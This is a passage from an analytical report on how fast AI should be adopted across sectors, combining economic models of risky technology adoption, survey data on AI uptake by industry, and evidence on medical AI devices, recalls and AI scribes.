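Tsoy's firms choose how much to spend on safety, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examine when firms should start using a new technology. In their model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, a "disaster" occurs, after which every sector still using it suffers damage each year. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others cannot.

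Nobody knows at the start whether the technology will cause a disaster. Each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so it makes sense to begin with the sectors where it could do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman work out the right time for each sector by comparing this year's gain with the expected cost of getting stuck. In the version where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when:

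*Q* − *Q*ₒ > *µλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*/(*ρ* − *g*)]

The left side is the extra output from switching, where *Q* is a year's output from the new technology and *Q*ₒ is a year's output from the old one. On the right, *µ* is the chance that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology in any one year.

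The bracketed term is the loss from getting stuck. The sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology, and it suffers damage of *δQ* each year while producing only *Q*. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate, *ρ* − *g*, converts a growing yearly amount into its present value. The old technology's output grows at its own rate, *g*ₒ.

In their main numerical example, *µ* is 0.2, *λ* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.5, so the yearly chance of getting stuck starts at 0.005, or one in 200. The discount rate is 4%, the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. Both begin at the same quality, and damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors. With these numbers, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

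If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because damage in the model grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay loses little value when future output is growing almost as fast as people discount it. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also try damage that stays fixed as the technology improves, and the best path is then much faster. The 40 years should not be treated as advice about AI, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right numbers are very uncertain.

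A firm deciding for itself uses the same condition but replaces the social damage, *δ*, with the private damage, *γ*, the part that falls on the firm. If *γ* is smaller than *δ*, the right side is smaller and the firm switches too early. The table uses the same numbers to compare three invented sectors.

| Sector | Social damage (*δ*) | Private damage (*γ*) | Best year to switch | Year firms switch |
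|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large harm, firms bear little of it | 4 | 1.5 | 40 | 24 |
| Large harm, firms bear most of it | 4 | 3.5 | 40 | 38 |
| Smaller harm, firms bear nearly all of it | 2 | 1.9 | 29 | 28 |

Firms that bear little of a large harm switch to the new technology first, 16 years too early, although the sector with the smaller harm should go first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Firms in such a sector might keep using the technology even after the disaster if their private damage is smaller than their output from it.

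The condition does not depend on the size of the sector. A sector twice as large gains twice as much from switching and risks twice the damage, so both the best date and the date firms choose stay the same. In this theory, a large market does not by itself make firms adopt too early. Adoption would come earlier in large markets if firms there bore a smaller share of the harm, could switch back more easily, or had work that especially suited the technology. The model has only one firm in each sector, so it leaves out pressure from rivals.

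### Can a tax restore the right order?

A tax on using the technology can make a firm act as if it bore the whole harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the right tax in each sector is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

*µλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q*/(*ρ* − *g*)

In the sector where firms bear only 1.5 of a damage of 4, the tax starts at 0.005 × 2.5*Q*/0.014, or about 0.89*Q*. That is 89% of what the technology would produce there. The tax starts at 0.18*Q* where firms bear 3.5 of the 4, and at only about 0.04*Q* in the sector with the smaller harm. The taxes fall relative to output as years pass without a disaster. By year 24, when the firms in the first row of the table would have switched, their tax is about 0.31*Q*. It still deters them, because the new technology's advantage over the old one is only about 0.14*Q* by then.

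Setting a separate tax for every sector requires knowing the damage in each in detail. A uniform tax would be simpler, but it adds the same cost for every firm, so it can delay firms but not change their order. Those with the lowest private damage still switch first. In the example, a tax high enough to hold back the first sector until year 40 would delay the other two even longer, although one of them should have switched in year 29. A uniform tax can produce the best result only when the sectors with greater social damage also have greater private damage.

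A government could instead delay only the more harmful sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" in which sectors below a certain level of social damage choose freely when to switch, while the rest must wait until a set date. (Regulators more often use "sandbox" for a supervised trial with a small number of users.) If the government set the damage limit at 3 and the date at year 40, the low-harm sector would switch in year 28, only a year early, and the other two would switch at the right time.

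Acemoglu and Lensman prove that at least one such policy is better than doing nothing whenever firms bear less than the full damage, and that adding a uniform tax is generally better still. The regulator has to know which sectors could do the most harm, a requirement they consider reasonable. They compare it with the proposal for the EU's AI Act, which applied different rules to uses it classed as high risk, such as critical infrastructure and managing workers.

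### What if only use reveals the harm?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn more about a technology over time, even if nobody uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues that some harms become visible only when people use AI in ordinary life. If so, people learn nothing about those harms by waiting, and adopting sooner may be the only way to find out whether the technology is safe.

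The model has two periods. In the first, the more widely people use the technology, the more likely they are to discover any harm. The table shows how widely people should use the tool that brings a benefit of 1 and may also do harm of 3 in the first period, if results in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. The last column assumes that a laboratory test would be certain to find any harm, but only by the start of the second period.

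| Chance of harm | Nobody learns anything | Learn from use, can stop | Learn from use, cannot stop | Learn in the lab, cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everywhere | Everywhere | 59% of cases | Nowhere |
| 35% | Nowhere | Everywhere | 46% of cases | Nowhere |

When the chance of harm is 35%, the tool is slightly worse than nothing on average. If people can stop using it, it is still worth using everywhere, because the expected loss in the first period is small and they learn from that period whether to continue in the second. If they cannot stop, cautious partial use is best. For a pessimist, that means adopting the tool sooner than they otherwise would, while an optimist should hold back.

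If a laboratory test can find the harm, there is much less reason to use the tool early. A pessimist who can stop later should wait for the result, which makes the tool worth 0.59, compared with 0.54 if used at once. An optimist who can stop later should still start immediately, because the tool is beneficial on average and using it doesn't interfere with the test.

Gans accepts that testing before release works in many fields, including medicines, building codes and the safety of physical products. It works less well when the effect of AI depends on how people respond to it. For example, generative AI could make students' work harder to assess and reduce their motivation, but it could also give them new, personalised ways to learn. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everybody uses it.

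The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a test before release could reveal the harm. A hospital can test scan-reading software on past cases and then run a trial with a few thousand patients, so the argument for waiting is fairly strong. The argument is weaker for an effect on society that nobody can reproduce in a trial. It also matters whether people can stop using the technology, since Acemoglu and Lensman recommend caution because they may not be able to.

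Gans's argument, like the earlier example of using a tool at once, depends on people noticing harm when it happens. In the model, full use always reveals a harmful technology by the end of the first period. Real use often reveals much less. A school may use an AI tutor for years without comparing its pupils with similar pupils who had no tutor, and people who stop checking a tool's answers will not discover its mistakes.

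Firms may not look for such harm voluntarily. Gans's model describes what a planner should do for society, not what a company will do for profit. Guerreiro and colleagues find that developers don't make the best testing and release choices for society, because they don't count all the harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues also quote a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the only way to address AI's risks was "to ship product and learn". A company that follows this approach decides for itself what to record and whether to stop.

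A limited release can avoid much of the conflict between learning and caution. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance of learning whether a product is harmful rises quickly with the first few users and reaches 100% at some number of users, which may be far below the whole population. If that number is 10,000, for example, 2,500 users might give a 50% chance of finding out. Releasing the product to 10,000 people in a country of 50 million would then reveal as much as releasing it to everyone.

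They propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a product immediately or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. In their model, this produces the best outcome even if the regulator never learns what the developer believes about the risk. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also favours small-scale experiments over a general pause, because people can find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

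Companies sometimes limit a release when no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to help it learn about risks before wider use. Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would do this. One example cannot show how often firms will hold back, particularly when a rival is ready to sell a similar product to the same customers.

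A test on 10,000 people can't reveal harms that appear only when almost everyone uses a product, such as a general loss of trust in written evidence. Gans's argument for learning through wide use is strongest for these harms. But wide use is also likely to be the hardest to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

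## Has AI gone first to the largest and riskiest sectors?

If large markets attract AI sellers, uptake should be highest in the sectors with the most money to spend. If firms hold back where accidents would cost them most, uptake should be lower in dangerous work such as medicine. Official surveys in the United States and Britain allow a rough check of both predictions. They measure fairly well how many firms and workers use AI, but provide much less information about what depends on it.

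### How does the Census Bureau count AI users?

The most detailed American figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming is split into six groups. The bureau surveys a different group every two weeks, so each business is asked to respond once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses replied in the winter of 2025–26, which still produced about 117,000 responses.

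The reported rate of AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, compared the national rate under the two wordings, which was 10% in September 2025 with the old one and 17.3% in November with the new one. If actual use changed little in those two months, about four in ten of the firms using AI were using it only for purposes other than producing goods or services.

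The new wording raised the reported rate of AI use by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, a 47% increase, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, a 159% increase, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). Professional firms were therefore nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

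The bureau changed the question again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). So far, the change seems to have had little effect on the national rate. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the survey data, gives 24.6% for the last survey before the change, 24.2% for the first one after it and 25.0% for the survey ending on November 1. In health care, the rate dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% and then rose slightly to 25.3%. Goldschlag puts the standard error for a single sector at 1 to 3 percentage points, so the drop in health care may be due to chance.

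Sector figures for the autumn are harder to find than national ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May AI use rates of 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* has newer figures from July for information, professional services and finance. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* places education very close to finance. The table compares the latest rate for each sector with the national rate at about the same time.

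| Sector | Firms using AI | When | All US firms at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 43.7% | July 2026 | About 22% |
| Professional services | 37.6% | July 2026 | About 22% |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | July 2026 | About 22% |
| Education | Close to finance | Spring 2026 | About 20% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | To November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |
| Retail | About 14% | To May 3, 2026 | 19.8% |

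Health care is therefore about average on this measure, and its small lead over the national rate has been shrinking. Within health care, Kent Applied found that nursing homes and other residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. The education figure leaves out public schools, which most American children attend, because the bureau surveys businesses, not governments.

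### What do firms use AI for?

Bonney and colleagues analysed answers to extra questions the bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. Among firms using AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. Firms were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing. Most firms using AI (57%) used it in three or fewer business functions.

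The tasks were mostly office work too. Writing and editing was by far the most common use of generative AI, at 85%. About half of the firms used it to search for information or technical help, and 47% used it to analyse documents. Two-thirds of AI users said it only helped workers with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

A British government survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), found much the same in telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that uptake had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 81% named administration as a use, 71% marketing and 66% IT. Only 14% of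 businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. Half of adopters reported higher productivity, but they described the gain as modest.

Few large American companies have published their own measurements of AI's effects. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which only 10% of S&P 500 management teams had quantified AI's effect in a specific use, and only 1% had quantified its effect on earnings. Firms that start with marketing copy may see no need to measure the results, since a dull advertisement does little harm.

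### Do the other surveys give the same ranking?

Allen compared the Census figures with two other American surveys from late 2025 and found very different levels of uptake. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives reported which of seven kinds of AI their firms used, and the firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force.

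Part of the gap comes from how statisticians count firms of different sizes. Suppose a sector has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 1,000 workers, and only the big firm uses AI. Uptake is 1% if each firm counts equally, but about 50% if each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. In the United States, fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers.

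Allen thinks the mix of firm sizes is the most important reason for the gap, but it cannot explain most of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted Census rate of only 32%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census rate in spring 2026 was just 37%. The executives must therefore be counting much that Census respondents leave out. The Atlanta survey's list includes robotics and data processing with machine learning, which may remind executives of systems they would not otherwise have thought of as AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI.

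Despite these differences, the sectors rank in nearly the same order in the Census survey and the survey of workers. The table also shows which sectors are among the five largest in the US economy by total output or by jobs. Allen took those rankings from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Sector | Among the five largest? | Firms using AI, end of 2025 | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
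|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | Yes | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | Yes | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | No | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | No | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | Yes | About 12% | About 40% |
| Accommodation and food | Yes | 8% | 21% |
| All sectors | | 18% | 41% |

Only professional services and finance change order, and they are within a few points of each other in both columns. Worker uptake has since risen further. In professional services, it was 69.5% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.1% two years earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

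The ranking is less stable across countries and versions of the question. In the British survey, information and communication also came first (61%), but real estate was second (45%), ahead of finance and business services (both 39%). Dwelly, the company that publicised the real estate figure, manages rented homes and promotes its use of AI as an advantage. Under the old Census question, education was ahead of finance in May 2025, by 15.1% to 11.6%, according to Open Minds' *Ctrl + Staff*. Finance then caught up quickly, with its rate rising by 127% in the year to September 2025, when uptake in most other large sectors was slowing.

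Some sector rates rest on very few answers. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* put uptake at 49% in "other business services", but that figure comes from only 47 employers, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Its education sample was just 72 employers. The larger British survey and the Census survey are much better guides, though neither can reliably distinguish two sectors that are a point or two apart.

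### Have the largest sectors come first?

AI has not gone first to the largest sectors, if "largest" means total output or jobs. The information sector leads on every measure of AI use, but it is not among the five largest American sectors by output or jobs. Manufacturing is among the five largest and ranks near the bottom in AI use. Accommodation and food is the fourth-largest employer and ranks last. Health care and retail are also among the largest sectors, and about 20% of health care firms and 14% of retail firms used AI in the surveys around the end of 2025 and in spring 2026.

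Uptake follows output per worker more closely. Among the large service sectors that Allen compared, finance and professional services have both the highest output per employee and the highest uptake. This is consistent with the idea that revenue attracts AI sellers, because saving an hour of a banker's time is worth more than saving an hour of a waiter's. But bankers also do more of their work in text and numbers, which language models can handle, so the same pattern would appear even if sellers ignored revenue.

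Total output is only an upper limit on market size. Payment data come closer to measuring it. Ramp, whose platform American businesses use to manage spending, records which of its customers pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% did so in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but it covers only Ramp's customers. The Census rate for all employers was about 24% that month.

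Ramp's index also counts a café that pays $20 a month for a chatbot the same as a hospital group that pays millions for scan-reading software, and it leaves out firms that use only free tools. Ranking sectors by market size would require the amounts each one pays, which neither this index nor the Census survey provides. The evidence therefore rules out a simple link between a sector's size and its uptake, but not a link between uptake and what sellers can expect to earn.

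### Software development

Software development is the best example of a valuable market that AI reached early. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the workers' survey to show that uptake was highest in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing. Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the AI industry's investment even if most other workers use little AI.

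The sector figures are a poor substitute for a direct count of programmers. The information sector includes broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies, and many firms that write software for others belong to professional services. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* comes closer by reporting which tasks firms use AI for. Among North Carolina firms that used generative AI, 34% in information and 24% in professional services used it to write or correct code. Even in information, the sector with the highest uptake, most of these firms did not use it for programming.

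Early use of AI is easier to defend in programming than in medicine because mistakes show up sooner. A programmer can run the code at once, test it against cases with known answers and restore the previous version if it fails. Many ordinary bugs would therefore meet the earlier example's condition for immediate use, that people will very probably find and stop any harm within a year, whereas a missed tumour might not be found for years. Some software faults, particularly security holes, also stay hidden, and a bug in a hospital's system can do as much damage as a bad diagnosis. Still, high uptake in software is much weaker evidence of premature deployment than the same rate would be in medicine.

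### Have the riskiest sectors come first?

The surveys give little sign that AI has gone first to the largest and riskiest sectors. Uptake is high in finance, where a wrong decision can deny someone a home loan, but about average in health care. Bick and colleagues found the lowest uptake in personal services and in tasks that require manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of this work involves care or safety, and they suggest that responsibility and liability may limit the use of AI there.

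That pattern is encouraging, but a sector's overall adoption rate can be a poor guide to how common dangerous uses are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of firms in one sector use AI, and one in 50 of those lets it influence decisions that could seriously hurt someone. In another sector, 25% of firms use AI, and one in ten of those lets it influence such decisions. The first sector would rank higher in a survey of AI use, although dangerous use is about three times as common in the second, at 2.5% of firms compared with 0.8%.

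These data contain almost no information about law. Professional services has a rate of 37.6%, but the category includes accountants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms as well as lawyers, so the rate among law firms could be almost anything. Some health-related firms are also counted outside health care. Allen notes that drug companies count as manufacturers and life sciences research firms as professional services.

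Firms may also not know whether they use AI. In the Census surveys of late 2025, 10 to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" to the question about AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, so a clinic's answer may leave out a doctor who privately asks a chatbot about a patient. A bank that has used machine learning to score loan applications for years may not think of it as AI. These omissions matter especially here because they include some of the most consequential uses.

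Simple uptake figures also don't show how often people use AI. In the workers' survey of November 2025, 41% used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The FRED Blog reports that the share of all work hours in which people used it has grown from 4.1% to 6.3%. Even brief use can carry high stakes, though. A radiologist may accept a program's finding on a scan in seconds, while a marketing assistant may spend all morning with a chatbot.

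The old Census question, though flawed, came closer to measuring high-stakes use, because a hospital that used AI only for its advertising had to answer no. In May 2025, the rates under that question were 23.2% in information, 19.2% in professional services, 15.1% in education, 11.6% in finance and 8.3% in health care, according to Open Minds. Health care, where mistakes can do the most physical harm, had the lowest rate of the five. But a hospital would have given the same answer whether it used AI to draft patient letters or to choose drug doses.

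## How much medical AI has been shown to help patients?

Health care uses AI about as much as the average American sector, but surveys of AI use don't measure whether the tools work. Regulators review some medical AI before it is sold, including software that reads scans. In the United States, note-writing assistants, health chatbots and the algorithms insurers use to decide what to pay for usually go into use without this review. Researchers have rarely tested whether any of these products make patients healthier.

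### Cleared devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k), the "substantial equivalence" route described earlier, in which the maker compares its product with one already on sale, called the predicate. Technical tests and stored patient data are often enough. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* explains that a device with no suitable predicate must take one of two stricter routes. De Novo requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness, and premarket approval, which covers the riskiest devices, requires clinical evidence.

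Predicates can form a chain. The FDA may clear product C because it resembles B, which it cleared because it resembled A. If A went on sale with little evidence, C can too, even though it may be quite different from A.

The number of medical AI devices is growing quickly. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted 1,430 authorisations by the end of 2025. The FDA granted 331 of them in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014.

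*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh et al., August 2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the public registry | 12 | 0.9% |
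| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here are death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for these outcomes, and three measured a process such as workflow. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and a quarter enrolled fewer than 100 people.

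These figures almost certainly understate the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly by collecting registry numbers from the FDA's summary of each device, and a trial that began after clearance would usually not appear there. For example, the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier seems to be missing, because every single-country trial among the 34 was in the United States. Yet the FDA has cleared the software that trial used, Transpara, and the paper cites an early report from the trial. The figures may also overstate the evidence in one way, because the paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that they follow new patients, but its own breakdown classes four as retrospective.

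The figure is much higher under a looser standard. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, report that 505 of 903 devices (56%) had some clinical performance study on record. Many devices therefore have evidence of accuracy, but very few have evidence that they improve patients' health.

Not every device needs a trial on health outcomes, since some only take measurements for a doctor to check. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by how independently they act, or compare them with devices that don't use AI, which may have just as little evidence.

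They attribute the shortage of trials partly to money. Investors in health AI companies reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps. In the model of release dates above, a firm loses money by waiting for proof if its buyers would pay the same without it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That might be enough for a tool used on very sick patients, but not for screening. In the Swedish trial, 1.76 women per 1,000 in the usual-care group had a cancer that screening missed. At that rate, a trial of 2,000 women would have only about three or four such cancers, far too few to tell a good program from a bad one. The right size depends on how common the outcome is, so a single minimum could produce many inconclusive trials.

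### Do recalls reveal hurried products?

A company recalls a device when it withdraws the product or corrects a fault, which for software may mean an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

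Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjusting for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices as for private companies' devices, with a wide 95% interval of 2.4 to 14.6. With 6.3% of all devices recalled, a ratio of 5.9 would mean that public companies recalled roughly 10% of their devices and private ones roughly 2%.

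Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch faster, which would fit the theory that impatient firms skip evidence that is slow to gather. Their suggestion also fits their finding that devices without clinical testing made up 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. However, these percentages seem to count recalls rather than separate devices, so a few products with repeated recalls could account for much of the difference.

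Wider sales could produce the same pattern even if no company rushed. Suppose two devices have the same fault, and each unit in use has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a year. If hospitals use 50 units of the first device and 1,000 of the second, the chance that somebody notices the fault within a year is 5% for the first and 63% for the second. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for the number of units in use. Their figures imply that a public company's recall covered about seven times as many units as a private company's, which suggests that public companies' products were much more widely sold.

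Recall rates also differ by product type. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Large listed companies make many of the scanners and other machines that contain AI, and machines can fail in ways that software cannot. Ren and colleagues did not test company ownership, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so neither study separates the effect of ownership from that of hardware.

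Sales and hardware probably explain much of the gap between public and private companies, though investor pressure may add to it. A better test would compare recalls per unit in use, or follow the same companies before and after they went public. If faults are more likely to be found in products with more users, recall records will also make large markets look worse than small ones, even when the products are equally good.

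Clinical testing before sale is a more promising predictor of recalls, but the evidence for it is also weaker than it first looks. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found that companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, but the gap shrank once they allowed for other features. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, the strongest predictor was the number of patients in a device's trials. Its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' dataset, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

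Some of the problems behind recalls would be hard to find in a test on past cases. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 12 had reports of people using the device improperly or in ways its maker had not expected, 11 had reports of software faults, and 10 had reports of wrong output.

*From model failure to system harm* describes 266 safety reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. We cannot work out from them how often AI devices hurt patients, because they do not show how many patients the devices served or how many harms went unreported.

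### The Epic sepsis model

Recalls also miss products that work as designed but do little good. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, more than half of American hospitals deployed it. Epic did not need FDA clearance to provide it to them.

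Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently on hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so among 1,000 patients the model would catch about 23 of the 70 with sepsis and raise alerts for about 157 patients without it.

Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues found 0.63, and Epic later overhauled the model. Hospitals had widely adopted it based on Epic's figures, which overstated its accuracy at this hospital, so the episode fits the definition of premature deployment well. Sepsis can kill within days, and a nurse who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

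### Note-writing assistants

AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, have spread quickly. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* how the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, introduced one to more than 4,000 clinicians in four months. The contract with the vendor, Ambience Healthcare, set targets for how many clinicians started in each stage of the rollout. Over a year later, clinicians had used the tool in more than 3.5 million visits. Ambience employees helped write the paper, which reports use and satisfaction but not the accuracy of the notes.

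Quirónsalud, a Spanish hospital network, built its own AI scribe and let doctors choose whether to use it. The share of outpatient visits in which they used it rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to about 31% at the end of 2025 (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*). Uptake was lower in British general practice. In an August 2025 online survey of 1,003 family doctors, 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to start soon (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI in primary care*).

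AI scribes have better evidence than most medical AI because hospitals have tested them in controlled trials. Those trials measured how doctors spend their time and how they feel, but not whether patients do better. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) describes a 24-week trial by Afshar and colleagues with 66 practitioners. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but on staggered dates. The scribe saved about 22 minutes a day on notes and reduced exhaustion, but did not clearly make practitioners feel more fulfilled by their work.

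The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. It compared the change in adopters' working time with the change among their colleagues over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that altered everyone's work at once. For every eight hours of scheduled patient visits, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes and 13 fewer on the records system as a whole. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside normal hours did not change significantly.

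At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have the scribe. Those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to sign up, so the average saving for all clinicians might be smaller. However, adopters who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes, and only about a third of adopters were known to use it that much.

The time savings from AI documentation tools are modest compared with those from human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36%, compared with about 10% for the AI tools in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues. The settings differ, and a human scribe costs much more.

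Pooled results leave the size of the benefit uncertain. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation burden, but the studies were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled results on documentation and could not rule out either a large time saving or a moderate loss.

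The effect on burnout is harder to interpret. In the trial of two scribes described earlier, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, only one product saved time, but doctors given either product scored better than the control group on a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, by 2.7 and 2.8 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The tools may help by letting doctors look at the patient instead of the keyboard. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement could come from hope or novelty. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were unlikely to explain all of the fall in burnout found in earlier studies.

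Accuracy has received much less attention. In a survey by Blease and colleagues, 32% of the 141 British doctors who used AI scribes said they saw errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors as significant to critical. Users reported more trouble when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, or when the patient's first language was not English. Blease and colleagues warn that the patients who most need careful notes may therefore get the worst ones. The survey relied on volunteers' impressions, and nobody checked the notes against recordings.

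In the Spanish study by Alcázar-Peral and colleagues, agreement between the AI's drafts and the notes doctors signed stayed between 87% and 89%. But a doctor who signs every draft without reading it would produce perfect agreement, so if doctors grow careless as they get used to the tool, agreement will rise while the notes get worse. Visits with the scribe were also no shorter on average, at 15.0 minutes compared with 14.7 without it.

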